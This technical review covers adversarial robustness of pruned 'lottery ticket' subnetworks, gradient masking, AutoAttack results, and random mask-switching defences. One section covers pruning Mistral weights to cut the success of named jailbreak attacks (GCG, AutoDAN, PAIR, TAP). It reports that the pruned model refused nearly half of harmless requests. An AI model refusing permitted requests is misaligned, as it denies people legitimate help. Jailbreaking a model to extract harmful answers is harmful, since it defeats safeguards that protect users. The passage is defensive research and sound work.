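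Each head and neuron has its output multiplied by a trainable coefficient. Adversarial training adjusts the coefficients and the weights together, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients towards zero. Every 0.05 epochs, the program checks which heads and neurons it would remove, and it stops this training once the list has barely changed in five consecutive checks. It then removes a sixth of the heads and 20 to 40 percent of the neurons, resets the remaining weights to their pretrained values, and fine-tunes them on clean text for ten epochs.

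| Model | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 | Speed compared with PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 11.8% | 28.6% | 17.9% | 6.8 to 10.1 times |
| Full BERT, PGD training | 30.2% | 36.8% | 18.1% | 1 |
| Full BERT, FreeLB training | 35.0% | 34.8% | 29.4% | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Zheng and colleagues' robust ticket | 58.6% | 35.2% | 28.6% | 0.4 times |
| Early-bird ticket | 63.8% | 41.0% | 28.8% | 7.0 to 13.7 times |

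These accuracies are again under TextFooler. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that takes less compute because it reuses gradients. The early-bird tickets trained faster than even ordinary BERT, because the adversarial phase was so short and computers can skip whole heads and neurons. By contrast, the search in Fu and colleagues' random networks found no robust tickets when it had to delete whole channels. The early-bird search removed far less, and the remaining weights were pretrained and could still change.

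The two papers report different AG News scores for their common baseline, ordinary BERT, at 14.9 percent in the first and 28.6 percent in the second. The main known difference is that Xi and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs instead of the usual three. Longer fine-tuning alone may raise accuracy under attack by as much as the robust ticket did in the first paper. The robust ticket's lead over ordinary BERT on AG News was 13.6 points in the first paper and 6.6 in the second. On IMDB its lead stayed above 40 points, so longer fine-tuning cannot explain that result. For both IMDB and AG News, Xi and colleagues attacked only 500 texts, which gives each figure a standard error of about two points. The early-bird tickets' five- or six-point lead over the earlier robust tickets is therefore uncertain.

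On IMDB, accuracy under attack depends heavily on how the deletions are spread over the layers. It was 1.2 percent when Xi and colleagues removed the same share of heads and neurons from every layer, and 63.8 percent when they ranked the heads across all layers together and did the same for the neurons. Natural accuracy hardly changed, at 91.5 and 91.7 percent. Uneven allocation had also helped the binary tickets of Liu and colleagues, but by only ten points.

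### Transformers since 2024

In 2024, Piras and colleagues wrote that research on pruning vision transformers and research on making them robust had "yet to meet", and that adversarial pruning remained largely unexplored in language processing. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), Si, Li and colleagues removed harmful connections from language models instead of searching for a small robust subnetwork. They deleted about 3 percent of the weights in Mistral models released in 2023 and 2024, and did not train the rest.

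The method collects safe and unsafe responses from each model and scores every weight on both. A weight's score is its size multiplied by the strength of the signals it receives while the model writes the response. The method then divides the unsafe score by the safe one to choose which weights to delete. Because the weight's size appears in both scores, it almost cancels, and the ratio mainly reflects which neurons are more active during unsafe responses. The method repeatedly picks the component with the highest ratios and deletes 10 percent of its weights.

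The attacks here are jailbreaks, prompts that an attacker designs to get a harmful answer from a model that would otherwise refuse. On Mistral-7B, pruning reduced the success rate of four such attacks:

| Attack | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.2% | 17.5% |
| AutoDAN | 45.7% | 0.67% |
| PAIR | 54.0% | 21.8% |
| TAP | 51.2% | 13.5% |

The pruned model also refused 46.0 percent of harmless requests, up from 22.7 percent, and its score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13. Some of the added resistance to jailbreaks may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse anything. Deleting 3 percent of the weights in a single uniform pass lowered the usefulness score to 2.70 and left 11.2 percent of responses to harmful requests unsafe, compared with 1.17 percent for the best version of the method. Si and colleagues call the deleted connections "unsafe tickets",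 but a model that keeps 97 percent of its trained weights is very different from a robust scratch ticket. In both cases, though, deletion alone changes how a fixed set of weights responds to an attacker.

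## Strong attacks and masked gradients

Robust accuracy under a given attack is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness. When the attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit or the attack missed one. Most robust accuracies reported for robust tickets come from PGD. Under gradient masking, the gradients PGD follows vanish or point the wrong way, so the attack fails and a fragile network looks robust.

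### How gradients become masked

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to be robust against white-box attackers, who know the network's weights and can compute its gradients. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks cut the accuracy of six of those to between 0 and 9 percent.

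Athalye and colleagues distinguished three causes of masked gradients. Gradients are shattered if the network contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or if numerical errors corrupt them. An attacker can get around this by substituting a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Gradients are stochastic if the defence adds randomness at test time, so that a gradient from one random draw misleads the attacker about the next. The attacker can then average over many draws. Gradients vanish or explode if the defence chains together a very long computation, which the attacker can get around with a change of variables.

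A network can also learn to mask its gradients. If training uses a weak attack, the loss falls when that attack stops working, even if adversarial examples remain. This happened to the dense VGG-16 from which Li and colleagues took a pruning mask. The network withstood single-step attacks but not PGD-20. A search for scratch tickets can have the same problem, because it favors any mask that withstands the attack used in the search.

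PGD adversarial training held up much better. Athalye and colleagues measured 47 percent robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' network at a perturbation size of about 8/255, close to the original claim. They believed that the network's gradients were not masked.

### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five kinds of test result that suggest masking:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
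|---|---|
| Single-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | The longer attack is stronger in principle, so it has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks, which use no gradients, beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| Attacks with no perturbation limit leave some accuracy | The attacker could replace the whole image |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Useful gradients should beat guessing |
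| A much larger limit barely helps the attacker | Every perturbation allowed before is still allowed, along with many new ones |

An attack bounded at 128/255 can replace an unlimited one when checking for the third sign. It can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can get more than 10 percent right on a test set with ten equally common classes.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published fuller guidelines for testing defences. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban (2020) considered these the best protocol available. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints* (2020) takes the first two signs from both works. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that an attack should succeed more often with more steps.

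The k-winners-take-all defence clearly shows the second sign. It makes the classifier's output jump abruptly as the image changes, so gradients are a poor guide for an attack. Croce and Hein tested a network with this defence on CIFAR-10, where its natural accuracy was 79.28 percent. AutoAttack's two versions of PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99 and 32.34 percent, and FAB, its other gradient attack, found no adversarial examples. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44 percent, and a longer run reduced it to 8.0 percent on a sample of 500 images. The original paper had reported 52.4 percent accuracy under attack.

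Passing these tests does not prove that a network's gradients are useful, and Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that masking is a matter of degree and that a checklist reveals little about the shape of the loss around an image. Croce and Hein found that researchers could overestimate robustness even when they tried to follow the 2019 guidelines.

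### Possible causes in a scratch ticket

The search uses the straight-through estimator, an obvious possible source of masked gradients, only to update the scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, it does not affect how PGD generates adversarial examples, so PGD's gradients are exact apart from rounding errors. Athalye and colleagues use the estimator to attack defences that first pass the image through a non-differentiable filter which changes it only slightly. The attacker computes gradients as if the filter were not there.

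A finished ticket also has no randomness and is no deeper than its dense parent, so pruning introduces neither stochastic gradients nor vanishing gradients caused by depth. Switching between tickets at random does add randomness, so it must be tested with attacks designed for it.

Serban cites a finding by Galloway and colleagues that binarized networks mask gradients more than full-precision ones and can therefore seem more robust than they are. Some binarized networks also force the signals between layers to +1 or −1, using a step function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. In the tickets of Liu and colleagues, only the weights are binary and the signals still pass through ReLU, so this problem does not arise.

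Oversized logits are a more realistic danger. For an image of class $y$ with logits $z_i$ and predicted probabilities $p_i$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i.$$

With two classes and a margin of 2 between the logits, $p_y$ is 0.88, so the error terms $p_y - 1$ and $p_i$ both have size 0.12. Changing the last layer of a ResNet from signed Kaiming constants to weights of ±1 multiplies the logits by 16. The margin becomes 32 and the error terms shrink to about $10^{-14}$.

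PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can follow a tiny gradient but not one that rounds to zero. These networks usually run in single precision, which cannot distinguish $1 - 10^{-14}$ from 1, so the term $p_y - 1$ becomes exactly zero and PGD loses the half of the gradient that would lower the correct logit. Above a margin of roughly 100, the probability of the wrong class also rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. An original margin of 6 or 7 reaches this level after multiplication by 16.

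Croce and Hein found this failure in a ResNet-18 that Atzmon and colleagues had trained for CIFAR-10. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. AutoAttack's version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only slightly, from the natural 81.30 percent to 79.67 percent. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no predictions, made PGD effective.

AutoAttack avoids the problem by running PGD with a second loss, the difference of logits ratio:

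$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{a - b}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $m$ is the largest logit of any wrong class, and $a$ and $b$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/3. Multiplying the logits by 16 gives 64, 32 and 16, and the loss is still −32/48 = −2/3. The factor also cancels in the gradient. On the network of Atzmon and colleagues, AutoAttack's targeted version of this loss left 41.16 percent accuracy, about half of what cross-entropy left. The older Carlini-Wagner loss uses only the numerator, so it does not depend on probabilities that round to 1, but an extreme rescaling could still make it fail.

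Logit size is therefore unlikely to explain the robustness of scratch tickets. Fu and colleagues mostly used signed Kaiming constants, which do not inflate the last layer. Liu and colleagues did use ±1, but their final normalization layer cancels the factor of 16, and they also tested with AutoAttack. Learned masking remains a possible explanation even when gradients are exact, because a loss surface can be smooth and still keep PGD from finding adversarial examples. Attacks that differ from the one used in the search can test for it.

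### AutoAttack results

AutoAttack's gradient attacks take 100 steps, compared with seven for PGD-7. Its two versions of PGD start with steps of twice the perturbation limit. When progress stalls, they halve the step size and restart from the best point so far. FAB and the PGD version with the ratio loss target each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 in turn. The Square Attack queries the network up to 5,000 times per image.

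Fu and colleagues found CIFAR-10 tickets with PGD-7, then tested them against AutoAttack, a Carlini-Wagner attack with an L-infinity limit, and Bandits, a black-box attack that only queries the network. The table lists robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 unless the heading gives another limit.

| Network | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, 12/255 | Carlini-Wagner | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
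| ResNet-18, dense | 46.39% | 41.13% | 48.99% | 66.99% |
| 5% ticket | 45.75% | 41.43% | 48.07% | 61.18% |
| 10% ticket | 45.30% | 40.84% | 47.95% | 63.82% |
| 20% ticket | 42.55% | 37.97% | 45.03% | 65.47% |
| 30% ticket | 45.14% | 39.94% | 47.76% | 65.03% |
| WideResNet-32, dense | 49.66% | 44.97% | 54.16% | 69.28% |
| 5% ticket | 48.90% | 44.76% | 51.53% | 66.04% |
| 10% ticket | 43.91% | 43.67% | 51.47% | 67.97% |
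| 20% ticket | 46.80% | 43.75% | 51.25% | 68.54% |
| 30% ticket | 48.91% | 44.53% | 52.95% | 67.75% |

The tickets with 5 percent of the weights come within a point of their dense, adversarially trained parent networks. The ResNet-18 ticket with 20 percent of the weights is further behind its dense network, by 2.08 points under PGD-20 and 3.84 points under AutoAttack. From PGD-20 to AutoAttack, the ticket's accuracy falls by 5.6 points and the dense network's by 3.8.

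Extra fragility of this size is not alarming. Piras and colleagues compared published PGD results for pruned ResNet-18 networks with their own AutoAttack results at the same or similar sparsity. For unstructured pruning with trained weights, accuracy was 2.9 to 6.4 points lower under AutoAttack. Serious masking produces much larger gaps. Eight of the models that Croce and Hein tested fell more than 30 points below their reported accuracy. PGD-20 may overestimate the 20 percent ticket's robustness by a point or two more than it overestimates the dense network's, but most of the ticket's robustness remains.

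The table lists 43.91 percent accuracy at 8/255 for the WideResNet-32 ticket with 10 percent of the weights, which looks wrong. The ticket's accuracy at 12/255 is 43.67 percent, only 0.24 points lower, while the other tickets in the table lose at least three points. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is also 7.6 points lower than under Carlini-Wagner, compared with a gap of 2 to 5 points for every other network listed. The figure may be a misprint of 48.91, which would remove both discrepancies, but this is only a guess. If 43.91 is correct, the ticket lost more than seven points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, the largest drop that can be calculated for any of these tickets.

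Fu and colleagues call AutoAttack an adaptive attack. It adapts its step size, but "adaptive" usually describes an attack designed for a particular defence, and AutoAttack runs the same set of attacks on every network. Their own defence-specific attacks target random switching, not single tickets.

### Black-box and transferred attacks

Black-box attacks should be weaker than white-box attacks, and the results in the table fit this. The ResNet-18 tickets have 61 to 65 percent accuracy under the black-box Bandits attack and 45 to 48 percent under the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack.

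Bandits is a fairly weak test, however. Croce and Hein ran the Square Attack on a dense ResNet-18 that Wong and colleagues had trained adversarially. The network kept 53.32 percent accuracy, compared with 43.21 percent under the full AutoAttack. The dense ResNet-18 of Fu and colleagues kept 66.99 percent under Bandits, so Bandits appears to be much weaker than the Square Attack. A network with moderately masked gradients could still score higher under Bandits than under PGD. AutoAttack includes the Square Attack, so its overall figures already count any adversarial examples that only a gradient-free search could find. Fu and colleagues do not list separate results for AutoAttack's four parts, which would have allowed a sharper comparison.

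A transferred attack uses adversarial images made for one network against another. It can expose masking because the attacker can take gradients from a network where they work well. Fu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 tickets on CIFAR-10 with images from three sources:

| Source of the adversarial images | 5% ticket | 20% ticket | 60% ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network trained on clean images | 74.35% | 79.22% | 77.33% |
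| Dense network trained adversarially | 62.01% | 66.78% | 64.93% |
| Ticket of the same sparsity from another random seed | 64.78% | 68.22% | 66.41% |

The 20 percent ticket has about 79.3 percent natural accuracy, and adversarial images made for the naturally trained network hardly reduce its accuracy. Those made for the adversarially trained network reduce it more, but running PGD-20 on the ticket itself reduces it much further, to 48.1 percent.

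Useful gradients would produce these results, but the evidence is weak because a transferred attack can also fail when the two networks have different weaknesses. The trained tickets of Li and colleagues shared more weaknesses with their dense network, since transferred images left them with 54 to 59 percent accuracy, only slightly above the roughly 50 percent left by direct PGD-20 attacks. Scratch tickets resist transferred attacks more strongly, even when the images come from other scratch tickets. The switching defence relies on a similar difference between tickets.

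### Larger perturbations

The results at larger limits are harder to explain. Going from no attack to AutoAttack at 8/255 lowers the dense ResNet-18's accuracy by 35 points, or 4.4 points for each 1/255. Raising the limit from 8/255 to 12/255 lowers it by only another 5.3 points, or about 1.3 points for each 1/255. The tickets' accuracy follows the same pattern.

Training a separate network for each limit might explain part of this, because training at 12/255 should improve robustness at 12/255. Fu and colleagues evidently did this on ImageNet. Their dense ResNet-18 has a natural accuracy of 56.25 percent in the comparison at 2/255 and 50.41 percent at 4/255, whereas a single network would have the same natural accuracy in both. Even so, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell from 37.09 to 25.46 percent, and that of the ResNet-101 ticket fell from 40.65 to 26.68 percent. On CIFAR-10 they also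 ran searches at 12/255 and 16/255, but they do not say whether the AutoAttack figures at 12/255 come from those networks or from the ones for 8/255.

Gradient masking from random weights or pruning probably does not explain the high accuracy, because the dense network shows the same pattern. For both the dense ResNet-18 and its 20 percent ticket, accuracy at 12/255 is about 89 percent of accuracy at 8/255. The cause, whether retraining or a fault in the test, seems to affect both networks equally, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

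Fu and colleagues also ran an L2 version of PGD on networks trained or found by search using only L-infinity attacks. The L2 norm measures the length of a perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

| Network | L2 limit 0.5 | L2 limit 1.71 | L2 limit 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, dense | 63.61% | 40.85% | 39.04% |
| 5% ticket | 61.11% | 43.81% | 42.25% |
| 20% ticket | 64.43% | 44.35% | 42.51% |
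| WideResNet-32, dense | 63.94% | 36.55% | 34.66% |
| 5% ticket | 65.96% | 47.75% | 45.96% |
| 20% ticket | 67.54% | 45.21% | 43.51% |

The figures at 0.5 are plausible. Croce and Hein tested five CIFAR-10 networks designed for L2 robustness at this limit and measured 66 to 73 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Networks trained for a different norm would probably score somewhat lower under an equally strong attack.

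At 2.0, the figures look too high. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of

$$\sqrt{3072} \cdot \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74.$$

An L2 limit of 2.0 allows every change within an L-infinity limit of 9.2/255, including all those within 8/255. It also lets the attacker make large changes to the few pixels that matter most. Against a linear classifier with normally distributed weights, an L2 limit of 2.0 is as powerful as an L-infinity limit of about 11.5/255. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L-infinity attacks gives limited robustness under other norms.

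Yet the 20 percent ResNet-18 ticket has 42.51 percent accuracy under the L2 attack, almost the same as its 42.55 percent under AutoAttack at 8/255. If all the figures come from the same ticket, interpolating between its AutoAttack results at 8/255 and 12/255 gives about 41.2 percent at 9.2/255. A perfect L2 attack would leave accuracy no higher than that, so this one apparently missed some adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues don't report its step size or number of steps. Tickets beat dense networks by up to 11 points under this attack, and Fu and colleagues conclude that tickets overfit less to one kind of attack. The leads could also mean that the L2 attack works less well on tickets. Testing both with AutoAttack's L2 version would help distinguish these explanations.

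Fu and colleagues also used the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, which left the dense ResNet-18 with 52.78 percent accuracy and its 20 percent ticket with 49.35 percent. These results probably come from the attack's fixed constant, although they resemble the third warning sign because the attack has no fixed perturbation limit. The constant sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and fooling the network, and attackers normally adjust it for each image. Here it stayed at 0.1, so the attack could produce a small perturbation that did not fool the network.

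Raising the perturbation limit until accuracy reaches zero would be a clearer test. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) did this for its own defence, and also checked that the loss grew linearly with the size of single-step perturbations. Fu and colleagues report neither check. They also give no results for single-step attacks or random sampling on finished tickets, so two of the five warning signs remain untested.

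Piras and colleagues recommend plotting robust accuracy over the whole range of perturbation sizes. They use an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, so one run gives the whole curve. Among three pruning methods with trained weights, HARP was the most robust at small perturbations, FlyingBird usually led only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA led at larger perturbations. They did not plot a curve for scratch tickets.

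### Tests by other researchers

The best independent support comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested their own version of the search with AutoAttack. With 20 percent of the weights left in every layer, their ResNet-34 ticket reached 43.23 percent accuracy, compared with 43.26 for the dense network. Fu and colleagues' ResNet-18 ticket reached 42.55 percent at the same sparsity. The two teams used different networks, weight values and training schedules but got results within a point of each other, without the unexplained figures at larger limits.

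Piras and colleagues got much worse results when they ran Fu and colleagues' code. The table gives natural accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network and data | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 60.92 / 14.31 | 56.93 / 16.76 | 48.90 / 15.16 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 75.81 / 26.99 | 71.45 / 23.94 | 64.16 / 14.80 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 79.89 / 34.15 | 74.90 / 31.94 | 61.55 / 25.35 |
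| VGG-16, SVHN | 88.74 / 43.99 | 87.64 / 41.91 | 88.42 / 41.25 |

The score of 14.31 percent is the lowest of the ten methods in the benchmark for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 90 percent of the weights deleted. The 45.30 percent that Fu and colleagues measured would have ranked fourth, behind FlyingBird (46.49), HARP (45.40) and PwoA (45.35).

A stronger attack cannot explain this difference, because both teams used AutoAttack. The tickets also differ in natural accuracy. The 10 percent ticket of Fu and colleagues correctly classified 77.71 percent of images with perturbations made for another network, so its natural accuracy was probably at least that high. The ticket of Piras and colleagues correctly classified only 60.92 percent of clean images. Their search evidently found a worse subnetwork, and they report trouble reproducing the CIFAR-10 results. The low scores suggest that the search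 is hard to repeat, but are little evidence about masked gradients in the original tickets.

Their SVHN results for VGG-16 are more favourable. With 99 percent of the weights deleted, the scratch ticket reached 41.25 percent, slightly more than HYDRA's 40.30 percent with trained weights, although FlyingBird reached 48.80 percent. A third team has thus found a robust ticket under AutoAttack, on a different data set and architecture.

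Tickets with trained weights have been tested less thoroughly. Li and colleagues used PGD, Carlini-Wagner and transferred attacks, but not AutoAttack, which came out in the same month as their paper. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered their tickets' accuracy by about one point, much as it did for the dense network, so there was no sign that the attack was stuck. Piras and colleagues later ran Li's method on CIFAR-10 with 90 percent of the weights deleted and measured accuracies under AutoAttack of 41.31 percent for ResNet-18 and 39.26 percent for VGG-16. The original VGG-16 ticket, with 80 percent deleted, had 45.73 percent accuracy under ten-step PGD. Part of the gap comes from the higher sparsity, and part probably comes from the stronger attack.

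The survey by Piras and colleagues also lists no AutoAttack test for the tickets of Cosentino and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, or Shi and colleagues. It wrongly lists none for Fu and colleagues, whose appendix includes the AutoAttack results above.

### Certificates

Attacks can only lower the upper limit on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, which rests on proofs, sets a lower limit. If the two limits are close, masking cannot have inflated the accuracy measured under attack by much. Croce and Hein describe an MNIST network with 93.96 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and a certified accuracy of 93.32 percent, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points.

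Neither Fu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report certified accuracy for their tickets. The closest result comes from Sehwag and colleagues, who deleted half the weights of a naturally trained VGG-16 and got 53.0 percent certified accuracy at a perturbation limit of 2/255. Deleting weights can therefore produce robustness that does not depend on misleading an attacker. But the weights in that network had already been trained, and the limit was a quarter of the usual 8/255.

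A certificate could also be used to check for masking, even if it is loose. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) modifies trained networks with a function that sets some values to zero, which could hide gradients. To check for this, the paper tests whether certified accuracy falls and also runs transferred and black-box attacks. Certified accuracy rose in most settings. The same check would work for a scratch ticket and its dense parent.

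### Compared with current robust models

Scratch tickets are about as robust as networks from ordinary adversarial training were when AutoAttack appeared. Croce and Hein measured 44.04 percent accuracy under AutoAttack for the large WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues, slightly less than the 45.75 percent of the ticket that keeps 5 percent of a ResNet-18's weights. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in their tests reached 59.53 percent.

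Robust training has since improved a great deal. In 2024, *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* raised one dense network's robust accuracy from 60.04 to 62.76 percent. (That network was trained with RST-AWP, where RST stands for robust self-training, not robust scratch tickets.) The best model in Bunzel's analysis of RobustBench reaches 75.28 percent. The best AutoAttack figure that Fu and colleagues report for a single ticket is about 26 points lower, at 48.91 percent.

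Much of that gap is unrelated to whether the weights are trained. Several of the strongest models Croce and Hein tested used additional training data, while the scratch tickets used only the standard 50,000 images. Fu and colleagues' dense WideResNet-32, adversarially trained on the same images, reached 49.66 percent, less than a point above the best ticket.

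## Random switching between subnetworks as a defence

Adversarial images made for one robust scratch ticket (RST) often fail against another. Fu and colleagues used this to build a defence called Random RST Switch (R2S), which stores several masks for one random network and picks one at random each time it classifies an image. Even an attacker who knows every mask cannot know which one will process the image.

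In the main experiments, the six masks kept 5, 7, 10, 15, 20 and 30 percent of the weights, and each was equally likely to be chosen. R2S runs only one subnetwork per image, whereas averaging the predictions of all six would take six runs. With ideal compression, six such masks for a ResNet-18 take up about 4.7 MB, a tenth of the space its 32-bit weights would need.

### Results when the attacker guesses the mask

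The main test used PGD-20 at 8/255. The attacker picked one of the six masks at random and made an adversarial image for it. R2S then classified the image with its own randomly chosen mask.

| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy, dense | 81.73% | 85.93% | 56.88% | 61.14% |
| Natural accuracy, R2S | 77.49% | 81.87% | 52.12% | 54.72% |
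| PGD-20, dense | 50.19% | 52.27% | 26.94% | 29.81% |
| PGD-20, R2S | 63.93% | 67.55% | 41.01% | 43.27% |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 version of R2S gained almost 14 points of robust accuracy over the adversarially trained dense network and lost about four points of natural accuracy. The robust figure is an average over two cases. The attacker's mask matches the one R2S uses one time in six, and a matched PGD-20 attack leaves about 48 percent accuracy. If $x$ is the accuracy when the masks differ, then

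$$63.93 = \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 48 + \tfrac{5}{6}\,x, \qquad x \approx 67.$$

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this transfer directly in *Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks*. Their ResNet-18 tickets correctly classified 65.5 to 69.9 percent of adversarial images made for ResNet-18 tickets of other sparsities. Fu and colleagues had found similar accuracy when the images were made for a ticket in a different random network. Tickets from the same random network therefore seem to share few weaknesses beyond those shared by tickets from different ones.

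By the same averaging, with accuracies of 48 percent when the attacker guesses the mask and 67 percent otherwise, four masks should give about 62 percent and seven about 64 percent. Fu and colleagues measured 61.03 and 64.02 percent. With more masks, the attacker would guess right less often, and accuracy would approach 67 percent but not exceed it.

The whole improvement over a single ticket comes from the attacker guessing the wrong ticket. It also has little to do with random weights, since switching between robust trained tickets worked slightly better.

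Fu and colleagues argue that this test loses no generality, because an attacker who chose a mask outside the set would do worse and all the masks in the set yield attacks of similar strength. They add that if attackers favoured certain masks, the defender could use the more robust ones more often. But these arguments only cover attackers who target one mask at a time. An attacker who knows the whole set can look for a perturbation that fools several masks at once.

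### When switching can help

For an image $x$ with true class $y$, the best attack on six equally likely masks solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta) \ne y\},$$

where $f_i$ is the classifier that mask $i$ produces. The sum counts how many masks the perturbation fools.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when switching between two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their error rates under the best attack on each. Let $q$ be the share of images for which an attacker can fool either classifier but no single perturbation fools both. Random switching beats the better classifier if and only if $q > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. The best choice is then to use each half the time, which gives an error rate of

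$$\frac{\eta_1 + \eta_2 - q}{2}.$$

Suppose two masks each have 45 percent robust accuracy, and so a 55 percent error rate under attack. If 10 percent of inputs have perturbations that fool each mask but none that fools both, choosing between the masks with equal probability lowers the error rate by five points, to 50 percent. If every input on which both masks are vulnerable has a perturbation that fools both, switching does not lower the error rate.

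An image made to fool one mask may fail against another even when a different perturbation would fool both, so poor transfer does not show that $q$ is large.

### Attacks on the whole set

Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that use all six masks, both built on PGD-20. Expectation over transformation (EOT) follows the average of the masks' gradients. Athalye and colleagues use EOT against randomized classifiers and usually estimate the average from random samples at each step, but with six masks an attacker can compute it exactly. The other attack, which Fu and colleagues call Ensemble, averages the masks' predictions and attacks the resulting classifier.

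The table compares these attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with attacks that target one randomly chosen mask. For EOT and Ensemble, the dense columns repeat the result under ordinary PGD-20, because averaging over a single network changes nothing.

| Attack | Target | R2S, ResNet-18 | Dense ResNet-18 | R2S, WideResNet-32 | Dense WideResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | One mask | 63.93% | 50.19% | 67.55% | 52.27% |
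| Ensemble | All masks | 59.05% | 50.19% | 62.10% | 52.27% |
| EOT | All masks | 57.59% | 50.19% | 64.98% | 52.27% |
| Carlini-Wagner | One mask | 54.02% | 48.99% | 58.55% | 54.16% |
| AutoAttack | One mask | 51.92% | 46.39% | 56.06% | 49.66% |

For ResNet-18, EOT cut the lead over the dense network from almost 14 points to 7.4. EOT was the stronger whole-set attack in this case, but Ensemble was stronger against WideResNet-32 and against both networks on CIFAR-100.

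AutoAttack lowered accuracy further than either, even though it targeted only one mask. A single ResNet-18 mask has about 45 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, so the averaging formula gives about 53 percent when the masks differ, compared with about 55 percent under Carlini-Wagner and 67 percent under PGD-20. Adversarial images therefore transfer between masks much better when a stronger attack makes them, and the poor transfer that motivated R2S is partly due to PGD-20 being a weak attack.

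### Why averaging gradients can fail

An attack that averages gradients can also miss perturbations that a simpler attack would find. In a hypothetical example, an attacker can change two pixel values by $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1. Two linear classifiers, each used half the time, compute the scores

$$s_1 = 2.5 + 2a - b, \qquad s_2 = 2.5 - a + 2b,$$

and a positive score is correct. Setting $a = -1$ and $b = 1$ makes the first score −0.5, so the switching classifier is wrong half the time. But the averaged gradient at the unmodified image points towards lowering both values. The attack ends at $a = b = -1$, where both scores are 1.5 and both classifiers are right.

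Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that PGD with averaged gradients can fail in this way even for linear classifiers. Their alternative, ARC, goes through the classifiers one by one. For each, it estimates the direction of the smallest change to the input that would produce a wrong answer, and adds a step in that direction to the current perturbation. It keeps the step only if the average accuracy of the set does not rise. In the example, ARC would first find a perturbation that fools one classifier.

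They tested ARC on a defence that switches between two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the second trained only on adversarial images made for the first. The defence was 61.61 percent accurate under averaged-gradient PGD, while a single adversarially trained network was 51.73 percent accurate under PGD. Under ARC, the defence's accuracy fell to 47.43 percent, below the single network's accuracy under PGD.

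The same study also tested the attacker from the main R2S test, which picks one classifier at random and runs PGD on it, and found that it too overestimated robustness. The study did not test R2S itself, whose masks are a harder target than this pair, since the pair's second network had no robustness of its own. Still, the result shows that surviving EOT is weak evidence that a switching defence is robust.

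### Which figure to quote

Attacks give only upper limits on robust accuracy, so the lowest result is the one to quote. For R2S on ResNet-18 that is 51.92 percent, 5.5 points above the dense network. The true figure is probably lower, because AutoAttack, though strong, targeted only one mask, and the attacks that covered all six, EOT and Ensemble, used 20-step PGD. Fu and colleagues report no version of AutoAttack that targets all six masks.

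Accuracy on one mask was 6.3 points lower under EOT than under PGD-20. As a rough estimate of what such an attack might do, the same drop from 51.92 percent would give 45.6 percent, slightly below the dense network's 46.39 percent.

R2S is also at least as robust in a single query as its masks are on average, because a perturbation aimed at the whole set cannot fool a mask on an image where the best attack on that mask alone would fail. Fu and colleagues give AutoAttack results for four of the six masks, which average 44.7 percent. If those results are accurate and the other two masks are similar, the true accuracy of R2S is between about 45 and 52 percent, or from about two points below the dense network to 5.5 points above it.

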